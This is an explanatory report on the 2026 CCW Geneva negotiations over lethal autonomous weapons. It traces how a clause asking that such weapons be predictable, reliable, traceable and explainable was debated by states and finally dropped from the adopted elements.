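# The predictability and reliability clause removed from the 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

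## What was being negotiated in Geneva?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons liable to cause excessive injury or to strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has 128 parties. The main treaty mostly provides a framework, and the restrictions themselves are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many of the parties now want a sixth protocol, on weapons that find and attack targets by themselves.

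In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE) ended three years of drafting with a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Earlier drafts included a clause stating that such weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the adopted text omits it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. How much the omission matters depends first on what kind of document this is and which weapons it covers.

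### The group and its mandate

The CCW's parties created the GGE in 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its "governmental experts" are diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments, not independent experts. Any party may attend, and 80 to 100 governments usually do, including all the major military powers, as a former member of the US delegation explained in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026). Campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) join the discussion but not the decision-making.

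Until 2023, the group met for two weeks each year, kept only the language everyone could accept, and started again the next year. In late 2023, the parties gave it a three-year mandate so that it could work on one continuous text. Its task was to agree, by consensus, on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

The mandate left open whether the "instrument" would be a binding treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. States that wanted a treaty could therefore regard the elements as a first draft of one, and states that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything. Both groups joined the final consensus. On 4 September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The following week Austria called for the same elements to serve as the basis for negotiating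 one. Its statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the November conference.

### How consensus works

The GGE adopts reports without a vote and only when no party objects, so any single party can block one. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. This meant that none of them had objected to the text, though some may not have liked it.

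The rule also prevents any party from deleting a phrase alone, because the text without the phrase needs the same general consent as the text with it. In practice, delegations bargain against a deadline. When a delegation says it cannot accept a paragraph, the Chair rewrites it, drops it, or keeps it and risks losing the whole report if that delegation doesn't give way. The other delegations have to decide whether the remaining text is still worth having.

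The December 2025 draft included a paragraph stating that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed it on 3 September 2026. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the softer "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but carried on negotiating. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package.

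The clause on predictability and reliability was still in the draft on the day of that warning. It was removed afterwards, and no state blocked the report in response.

Consensus gives every party the same veto, but the veto is more useful to a state that would be content with no report at all. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, and 70 of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership. For these states a thin text was probably better than none. The former US delegate had predicted in Just Security that without significant agreed elements the GGE would either end or lose many participants to another process. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has set out the arguments for leaving and for staying. Critics of the consensus rule point to the UN General Assembly, where two thirds of the members can carry a decision.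 The case for staying is that the GGE is one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control, and that rules on autonomous weapons would do little without those powers. It is fair to ask who pressed for the clause to be removed, but all the other parties accepted a report without it.

### The rolling text

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that the Chair had compiled from states' proposals and kept revising, which is why delegates called it the rolling text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. The June version went into a draft final report on 7 July, and the Chair circulated a revision of that report on 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left. On the evening of Friday 4 September, he proposed that delegates "stop the clock" and meet again at half past seven. They finished in the early hours of Saturday,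 but the report is dated Friday.

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts:

1. A characterisation of LAWS, which settles what the rest applies to.
2. The applicable law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, covers these weapons as it covers all others, and it binds states and people, never machines.
3. Prohibitions and human control. This part rules out LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use in which the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, for instance through limits on the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
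4. Measures across the life cycle of the weapon, from legal reviews (a state's own check that a new weapon is lawful) to testing, training and steps against biased data.
5. Accountability, including the investigation of incidents.

The Chair described the adopted text to the preparatory meeting in much the same order, so its structure seems to have stayed the same through the last week, even where the wording changed. The clause on predictability and reliability was in the fourth part.

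The third part refers to three basic rules of IHL without explaining them. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

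Someone has to apply these rules before the weapon strikes, based on what they expect it to do. An officer who has no idea what a drone will attack cannot weigh the likely civilian harm. This is why lawyers and diplomats were disputing engineering words such as "reliable".

### "Must", "should" and the status of the report

The report is not a treaty. France pointed out on 3 September that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, and Portugal added that delegates were neither codifying nor developing international law. States do not sign or ratify such a report, and departing from it is not in itself a breach of law. But its agreed language can supply the wording of a later treaty and help form customary law, which arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

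The legal force of each provision is shown mostly by one of three verbs. "Shall" is treaty language, and the paragraph on manufacture was dropped for using it. "Must" marks a duty that states already have under another rule, and "should" marks a recommendation. In the December draft, for example, states *must* take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of IHL by people under their jurisdiction, a duty that existed long before anyone discussed autonomous weapons. They *should* test LAWS, with realistic simulations of their use in operational environments.

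Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations, and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the fullest statement of the rules on attack. This was one state's reading, but it fits the Chair's explanation of why he would not turn a "shall" into a "should". On this reading, the sentences with "must" sound the most demanding but add the least, because they restate obligations that states already have. If the text contains any new requests of states, they are in the sentences with "should", the verb that introduced the whole fourth part in the December draft.

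The report ends by recommending that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

### Which weapons the text covers

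The rest of the text depends on paragraph 25, which characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC (2026) called the July version of the paragraph the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it. In the adopted wording, such a system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

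The important words are "is capable of". Before the adoption, on 4 September, the Chair recorded the group's understanding that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but did not adopt them. A manufacturer therefore cannot take an armed drone out of the category by selling it as remotely piloted if its software can also find and strike a target alone. A companion subparagraph keeps a system in the category even when its user employs it only to destroy equipment, so the word "lethal" narrows the category less than one might think.

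The text does not cover a system when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The Chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. If the personnel specify only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and which to attack, the system is still covered.

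Suppose two officers want to destroy enemy artillery. The first sends an armed drone over a valley with instructions to attack any howitzer it finds. The drone's software compares the camera image with the howitzers in its training data and selects an object, which the drone then attacks. The drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system because the officer chose only a category of target and the machine chose the object. The second officer uses the same software, with the same images, to mark and rank three probable howitzers on a screen, then picks the second and orders a missile strike on it. Here the software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. It falls outside the characterisation, as SIPRI observed of an earlier version of the rolling text. Had the clause on predictability and reliability stayed, it would have applied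 to the drone but not to the decision-support system, even though their recognition software may be identical and wrong equally often.

The boundary is not always clear. Norway tried to define the exception in the debate of 1 September, which the United Nations also transcribed. In its view, one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would count as a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would count as a specific group. Three known enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a specific group, even though a human had named each of them. Israel thought the essential question was who determines the target.

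The capability test and the exception are also in tension. If an officer sends a drone that could search for any target in a category against one identified truck, the drone has the capability but seems to fall outside the characterisation for that attack. The Chair replied that delegates should read the two sentences together, but this does not quite resolve the tension.

Networks make the line even harder to draw. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment a weapon can fire without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The Chair held that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing. Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In a modern network, one sensor may find a possible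 target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover a sensor or an analytical engine merely because it is able to contribute to such an attack. The text would then not cover the second officer's ranking software while a person picks from its list, but might cover it once someone connects its output to a launcher.

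## What did the deleted clause say, and how was it removed?

The clause was a subparagraph in the fourth part of the text, on measures across a weapon's life cycle. Under its parent paragraph, states should make sure that people can understand the capabilities, limits and expected effects of a LAWS. The subparagraphs listed ways to do this: testing, training and guidance for the personnel in charge, and, in the deleted clause, ensuring that the weapon was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

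Roughly speaking, users can anticipate what a predictable weapon will do, and a reliable weapon performs consistently. A traceable weapon leaves enough of a record for investigators to reconstruct what happened, and an explainable one lets people see why it picked a particular target. Listing these qualities as ways of understanding a weapon was slightly odd, since making a weapon reliable does not help anyone understand it. But listing them this way gave the clause a purpose, and on 2 September the Chair told delegates to read the clause together with the paragraph's opening words.

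Much of the evidence for the clause's wording comes from the United Nations' transcripts of the September session. Speech-recognition software produced these unofficial transcripts, which sometimes omit the letter identifying a subparagraph. But delegates quoted and criticised the clause in enough detail to show how it changed.

### How the wording changed

The four terms were in the text early on. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), a briefing by a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, lists "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" among the core elements of human control that the draft already reflected.

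The next full draft came out on 12 May 2025, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. That draft probably kept the terms, since the drafts that the Chair issued in September 2025 revised only the characterisation of LAWS, and some observers still regarded the terms as agreed in January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the Chair held an online consultation on 28 January for observers (states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups), where some complained that "previously agreed language on predictability, traceability, and reliability" was missing from his latest text.

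They were right that the terms were missing. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 contains none of the four. Its paragraph on understanding has only two subparagraphs, one on testing and one on training. The Chair told the observers that he had added these two to illustrate how states could ensure that people understand the weapons. Acheson describes the Chair's changes but gives no reason for the missing terms. The clause had therefore already been absent from one draft more than eight months before its final removal.

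The clause was back, as paragraph 39(c), in the draft final report that the Chair circulated on 7 July 2026. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July draft, attributes all four terms to 39(c). It also refers to a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". Those words were very probably in the clause, because Türkiye later objected that the Chair had removed "adequately" from before "predictable and reliable".

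The Chair had made that change in suggestions from early August. When delegates debated them on 2 September, the paragraphs had been renumbered and the clause was 40(c). According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "adequate" was ambiguous and that the earlier wording had covered only the weapon's operation, when its effects should be predictable too. British comments that afternoon show that this version had two sentences. The first dealt with predictability and reliability, and the second used the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" about the weapon's effects.

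On 3 September the clause became 39(c) again because the Chair had removed the earlier paragraph on manufacture, which moved the later ones up by one. He had also dropped "explainable" from the clause. "Adequately" was back, but only before "reliable". A speaker from Nottingham University, who found the standard unclear, quoted the phrase "adequately reliable manner". "Predictable" now appeared in the second part of the sentence with no qualifier.

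| Date | Document | State of the clause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | All four terms present | Article 36 |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | Terms probably still present | Reaching Critical Will for the date; Acheson for the inference |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None of the four terms | GGE on LAWS |
| 28 January 2026 | Online consultation | Observers complain that agreed language is missing | Acheson |
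| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, paragraph 39(c) | All four terms; "adequately predictable and reliable" | ICRC |
| 2 September 2026 | Chair's suggestions, paragraph 40(c) | All four terms; no "adequately"; effects as well as operation to be predictable | United Nations |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft, CRP.1/Rev.1, paragraph 39(c) | No "explainable"; "adequately" before "reliable" only | United Nations |
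| 4 September 2026, adopted early on 5 September | Final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 | None of the four terms | Human Rights Watch |

Because the July wording included "adequately", a state could follow the recommendation with a drone that searches a valley for howitzers, provided its operators could anticipate its behaviour well enough for that mission. Without the qualifier, a literal reader could insist on a drone that never surprises anyone. Türkiye raised this objection on 2 September, and Australia, Singapore and Japan also asked for "adequately", "sufficiently" or something similar. Britain proposed "sufficiently" before "predictable". The Chair's revision the next day added a qualifier but did not apply it to predictability, which had been Türkiye's main concern.

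### A recommendation, not an obligation

The clause was a recommendation, because its paragraph used the verb "should". Switzerland pointed this out on 3 September and argued that recommendations could therefore go beyond what IHL already requires. The replacement text that the United States offered for the paragraph also began with "States should". The United States and Türkiye did object to the verb in the preceding paragraph, on legal reviews, which used "must".

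Press accounts have tended to make the clause sound stronger than it was. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, described the deleted phrases as "requiring" AI weapon systems to operate in a predictable and reliable manner. The ICRC also wrote of "requirements", and Peru, in the English interpretation of its statement, spoke of "prerequisites", so the stronger wording did not originate with reporters.

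The same caution applies to another lost provision. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, refers to a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest wording in the December draft, also listed under "should", is a measure for a human to assess the legal obligations that arise from the way a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

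Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that supported the clause, told the meeting on 3 September that the measures for human control would have to become obligations once states negotiated a treaty. Ireland, which also supported the clause, wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that "our successors" could carry them forward.

### Two days of open debate

Some delegations had wanted to delete the clause before the final night. When the Chair opened the debate on 2 September, he asked delegations to discuss the concepts and not remain "stuck in a discussion over whether it should or should not be deleted". He acknowledged that some found the terms problematic, but said that others saw them as a crucial condition for using LAWS lawfully.

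Russia spoke first. It found the meaning of predictability, traceability and explainability in the clause unclear and offered to help define them. It said that without definitions, merely mentioning the terms would be "problematic for our delegation". By contrast, it asked the Chair in the same statement to delete three other provisions in full: on reviewing weapons after modification, on national mechanisms for investigating incidents, and on taking the elements into account in design and development.

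The United States had "serious concerns" about the clause and offered a replacement for the whole paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, states would conduct testing and evaluation "to assess the reliability" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, including the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The replacement also kept the idea that people should be able to understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, but tied this to the rules on attack in international humanitarian law. It kept reliability as something to test for and dropped the clause's other three terms, predictability, traceability and explainability.

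Most of the other speakers who discussed the clause that day wanted to keep or adjust it. Pakistan called the paragraph the most important in its section. Ukraine thought the wording reflected "ordinary common sense", since anyone responsible for such a weapon would want it to be reliable and predictable. Spain, Mexico, Peru and Panama supported the terms. Britain wanted to drop "traceable", which it considered close to "explainable", and keep the rest. The United Arab Emirates wanted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but no absolute technical requirements.

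Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed a way to keep the clause's content even if the clause itself was removed. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the university's speaker suggested working the substance of the four terms into other paragraphs instead of listing the terms together. The speaker thought much of it was already there, since the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, for instance, covers predictability. Traceability was the least well represented, so the speaker drafted a sentence saying that states should keep records "such as operational logs" that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

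The revised draft arrived on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms as agreed language under IHL or as having a shared meaning. He had kept the clause because it mattered to many others, and had tried to clarify what the concepts meant in this context. In the first round of reactions, delegations praised the draft as a package. Canada, Denmark, Finland, Bulgaria and the Republic of Korea said they could accept it as it stood, with the clause still in it. Chile regretted the loss of "explainable" but was ready to join a consensus. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept a weaker text.

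Nottingham University's speaker proposed definitions of all four terms that afternoon, which Russia had asked for the day before. No state referred to the definitions when the debate reached the clause.

That debate was short. Russia again spoke first on the paragraph, but only to propose a simpler sentence about testing. The United States then said its preference "would be to delete" the clause. It was willing to work with the concepts but expected this to take "quite a bit more work". Israel supported deleting the clause and objected most to "traceable". Türkiye welcomed the return of "adequately" and asked for a similar qualifier on predictability.

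Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru then spoke for keeping the clause or at least its concepts. Pakistan would accept qualifiers and agreed that absolute predictability was impossible. Austria and Ireland were open to other wording. Panama, which noted that 25 hours of the session remained, opposed deleting anything but would not insist on restoring "explainable". Peru said that if others wanted to remove terms, it would ask to restore "explainable".

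Six delegations, apparently including Brazil and China, were still waiting to speak when the Chair asked whether anyone had "a magic solution". He then set the clause aside for further work. According to the United Nations transcript of that exchange, two states had asked to delete the clause, and neither had called it a reason to block the report. However, the United States had said the day before that resolving its legal concerns with the remaining paragraphs was essential to consensus that week. A compromise still looked possible, but there was very little time to write one.

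### The last day

UNODA's page for the meeting shows no formal session on Friday morning. By Friday afternoon, the whole report was in doubt. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters article published during the talks, cited diplomats as its source for the two countries' opposition. The report that the group adopted in the early hours of Saturday did not contain the clause. The AFP story in The Express Tribune noted that the text was still unpublished when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, so the public could not immediately see that the clause had been removed.

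The fullest account of the hours in between appeared three weeks later, on 26 September, when the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through extensive deletions at the end of the talks. The Post based its report on three sources familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had reviewed, according to *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news site NV.

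According to Yu's summary, the two delegations revised the text intensively during the final 15 hours and deleted the language on predictable and reliable operation. Fifteen hours before the early hours of Saturday would be around late Friday morning, which fits the gap in the formal programme. A longer summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), describes a closed session with the United Nations cameras switched off and the civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to work on the text, almost twice the number of diplomats other delegations had. The changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up.

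Closed sessions are a normal way to negotiate a text. The Chair had held informal consultations for the convention's parties on earlier evenings that week, and Stop Killer Robots had told the meeting on Thursday that it would not be present at the next one. But because these sessions are closed, outsiders cannot check who asked for which deletion.

The number of lawyers in each delegation may have mattered more. A delegation of five can object to a change only if it has noticed the change and worked out what it does, which is hard at three in the morning when several paragraphs are changing at once. This may help explain why so many states that defended the clause on Thursday let it go on Friday night, although the fear of ending three years of work with no report could explain it equally well.

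Other sources support parts of the Post's account. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had brought forward at the last minute. This confirms the timing, but in the United Nations transcript Austria does not name the delegations or the clause. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States but does not say which state was responsible for which removal.

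The American role in the removal is well documented. The United States asked for the deletion in open session, with Israel's support, a day and a half before the clause disappeared. Russia's role is less certain. It objected on the record to the undefined terms and may well have welcomed the deletion. But the claim that Russian diplomats got this particular clause removed on the last day rests on the Post's unnamed sources and documents the newspaper reviewed.

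Russia and the United States disagreed in public about paragraph 27 on the same Thursday afternoon, so they were not simply acting as a bloc. Russia wanted to restore a statement that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", and the United States wanted to narrow it. IANS wrote that the two countries had "forced the removal" of safeguards, but the removal needed the other parties' acceptance under the consensus rule.

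According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also lost references to design and development, ethical considerations, and international law beyond IHL. According to the Post's account in 凤凰网, it also lost a provision on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike.

### The Review Conference

For the clause, the Review Conference's decision on future work mattered more than its endorsement of the elements. Endorsement would cover only the adopted text, which lacked the four terms. A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have let supporters of the terms propose them again. Ireland had already said on 3 September that the elements were not exhaustive and that states could introduce missing concepts later.

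The parties disagreed widely when they met to prepare for the conference. Austria argued that another mandate for mere discussion would not settle anything. Russia hoped the conference would endorse the report, but wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Britain and China supported a new mandate, but did not say in those statements that it should be a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

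In November, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban and settled for a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. States that want the clause back can still propose it during that work, but any party can keep it out again as long as the group decides by consensus.

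## Why did states disagree about the clause?

In the open debates of 2 and 3 September 2026, no state argued against reliability itself, and even the American replacement text kept it. States disagreed about the other three terms, and about whether a document on the law of armed conflict should set standards for how a weapon works.

The 2 September version of the clause had one part on operation ("predictable" and "reliable") and one on effects ("predictable", "explainable" and "traceable"). According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, Israel wanted to delete the part on effects and keep the rest with a qualifier. China asked the Chair to delete "predictable, explainable, and traceable", which are the three terms in the part on effects, in the same order. China may have been willing to keep the part on operation, though it didn't say so.

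### Undefined terms

Other states shared Russia's complaint that the terms lacked definitions. The United Arab Emirates said that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of predictability, traceability or explainability. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable", but did not know what traceability and explainability would entail for someone designing a weapon. Ireland replied that people in several disciplines understand these concepts. Norway replied that nobody ever settles every interpretation of a concept, and that years of debate had made these concepts clear enough to start from.

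Norway's reply is fair for a recommendation that negotiators would later rewrite. But the debate gave the complaint some support, because delegations used "traceable" and related words in at least three senses. Pakistan and Brazil wanted traceability so that someone could establish after an attack who was responsible. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain explained that afternoon that the technical term generally means the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. India, which had just objected to the word, proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" to stop weapons from reaching terrorists. That kind of tracing concerns where a weapon is, not how it chose a target.

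Suppose the drone that searches a valley for howitzers hits a tractor instead. A record in the British sense would show which image the software had mistaken for a howitzer, and perhaps which training data had caused the mistake. An investigator could use this to judge whether the officer who launched the drone had ignored a known weakness, so the British sense does serve Pakistan's purpose. But to establish who knew of the weakness, the investigator would also need records of test results, briefings and orders, and the clause did not specify which of these a state should keep.

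Britain preferred "explainable" alone but would have accepted "traceable" if the text tied it to explainability. Italy wanted to keep "explainable", arguing that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find and correct its biases. This, it said, would help states carry out the neighbouring paragraphs on bias.

During discussion of a different paragraph, Türkiye argued that the law had not yet settled which individual is responsible when a machine selects and engages the target. The Chair replied that this difficulty was "exactly why" the text had terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability.

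### The link to the rules on attack

The United States had a separate objection that definitions alone would not have resolved. It held that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such norm. The rules on attack apply to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a text that only requires a weapon to be understandable does not state what the understanding is for. The United States was open to some of the terms if someone could explain how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, it made the same point about the paragraphs on bias, saying that it was comfortable with most of the concepts but that a statement of their purpose was missing. Israel likewise found it unclear how "explainable" and "traceable" related to compliance with IHL.

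Pakistan had already given the fullest answer, on the morning of 2 September. The paragraph on human control calls for people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use will comply with IHL. To do this, they must be able to anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability), and their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves that way (reliability). Later paragraphs call for individual accountability and effective investigation, and neither is possible after an attack unless the weapon was built with traceability and explainability. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

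The ICRC called predictability and reliability "bridging concepts". In its working paper, it argued that the clause and paragraph 32 of the July draft, which prohibited using a LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, together put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. Under paragraph 32, for example, an officer may not launch the howitzer drone if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. To know whether that is the case, the officer needs somebody to have made the drone's behaviour predictable and to have checked that it stays so. Without the clause, the prohibition still applies, but the text gives states less guidance on how to find out whether they are violating it.

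On 3 September, Switzerland asked how a state can comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, if it cannot predict the effects of the system it wants to use. Ukraine, which is at war, also linked predictability and reliability to IHL, particularly to the balance between humanity and military necessity.

Israel had a more precise objection, which these replies do not fully address. It said that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected collateral damage, based on the information reasonably available before the attack. In its view, IHL does not separately require that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects before using it, and the unexpected often happens on a battlefield. Israel made this argument against the word "anticipated" in paragraph 32, then made a similar one against the clause, saying that requiring predictable effects might suggest more certainty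 than IHL demands.

The two sides were talking about different things. Israel was describing how the law judges a person's estimate, which can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Switzerland and Pakistan were describing what a person needs to make an estimate at all. An officer who knows that the drone mistakes one tractor in fifty for a howitzer can make a reasonable estimate, even if it turns out wrong, but an officer who doesn't know how often this happens has nothing to base an estimate on. So some degree of predictability follows from the rules on attack, as Brazil said, but Israel was right that the rules do not require certainty. The wording of 2 September did not distinguish between the two.

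The missing statement of purpose seemed easier to add. Pakistan was open to linking the paragraphs more closely to compliance with international humanitarian law, and wanted a similar link elsewhere in the text. Ireland thought such a link could be useful. The United States saw "an easy drafting way" to add one for the three paragraphs as a whole, but it had a separate, "more fundamental concern" about the clause, partly over the terminology itself.

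### Learning systems and "adequately"

Türkiye objected on technical grounds to the removal of "adequately". It said that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and that no one can guarantee it for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it.

Pakistan had defended the clause most fully, but even it did not ask for absolute predictability. Norway thought that no one reading the clause in good faith would take it to demand certainty, though it would consider a qualifier if that helped others. France pointed out that these weapons would use machine learning, and that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary. It wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before all three terms in the part on effects, and noted that the group's 2023 report had used such a qualifier. Singapore and Japan supported this. Britain, which also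 wanted "sufficiently", asked for "anticipated" before "effects", so that the standard would cover what people expect the weapon to do rather than everything it might do. The Republic of Korea instead suggested a separate paragraph with a softer verb, under which states could "seek to ensure" these qualities.

Despite so much agreement, the Chair had a good reason to remove the qualifier "adequate" from the clause, namely that it was ambiguous. A drone can be adequately predictable for one purpose and not for another, and a test engineer can't tell from the word alone when to stop testing. Restoring it would have satisfied Türkiye but left Russia with one more undefined term.

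Australia answered that the system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. "Adequately" can then be measured against those purposes. For the howitzer drone, the officer would have to be able to estimate the risk to civilians closely enough to apply the rule on proportionality. A rough estimate might do in an empty desert, but the officer would need a much better one beside a village with thirty tractors. The standard would vary with the mission, as the officer's legal duties already do.

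Australia's formulation would also have given the United States much of the link to IHL it was asking for. Australia offered it in support of the qualifier, and no speaker raised it again when states debated the clause on 3 September. By then the qualifier had been restored, but only before "reliable", the one term no state had criticized.

### Keeping the substance without the labels

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security took a middle position, proposing to spread the substance of the four terms over other paragraphs. They accepted that uncertainty about the terms was a valid concern, but disagreed that the terms had nothing to do with IHL. They saw predictability as an "implicit operational necessity" rather than a separate legal requirement, because the duties to take precautions and to assess proportionality presume that somebody can foresee the effects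 of an attack.

They argued that the text already covered much of this. For reliability, they cited one paragraph on the system's stability and performance, one on testing and one on bias in data. For explainability, they cited the opening words of the clause's own paragraph, under which people should be able to understand the weapon's expected use and effects, and a later paragraph on understanding its capabilities and limitations. They wanted their new sentence on operational logs to go in paragraph 47, which covers internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

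This was probably the best thought-out proposal of the week, since it would have met the complaints about both undefined terms and missing purposes. Its weakness was that it relied on other paragraphs, several of which the same critics were contesting. Israel wanted to strike "anticipated" from the prohibition, and the United States called that paragraph unclear and duplicative. Russia wanted to delete paragraph 47, while the United States, Türkiye and China wanted to change its "must" to "should". The next morning, according to another United Nations transcript, the Chair announced that he had cut the investigation paragraph, where the two institutes had wanted to put the logs, down to its essence. That afternoon, Britain noticed that the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action had gone, and that the sentence now seemed to lack an object.

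Labels are also useful in themselves, which is why Ireland wanted to keep them for later talks. A negotiator can hardly overlook a subparagraph containing "traceable", but may well miss a requirement that has to be pieced together from five paragraphs. In a statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had likewise asked states to preserve the provisions on all four terms and leave further refinements for the treaty negotiations it hoped would follow.

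### Existing law and national choice

Some objections applied to any international standard, however well drafted. China wanted the three terms deleted for reasons of sovereignty. It said states should respect each other's jurisdiction, national circumstances and military context, and avoid "overly penetrating or interfering in their domestic affairs". Clearer definitions would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it, since a precise international standard leaves less to national discretion than a vague one.

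At the preparatory meeting, Russia made a broader case for leaving the forms of human control to each state. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that LAWS could significantly reduce the harm that IHL exists to limit. Russia was speaking about regulation in general and did not mention the clause, which had already been removed from the text. But if existing law is enough and each state can choose its own methods of control, an international list of desirable qualities like the one in the clause is at best redundant.

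Türkiye also stated on 4 September that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond IHL. In the same statement, transcribed by the United Nations, it said the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It did not mention the clause either. The quoted wording of the clause would not have required a state to show its code or logs to anyone abroad.

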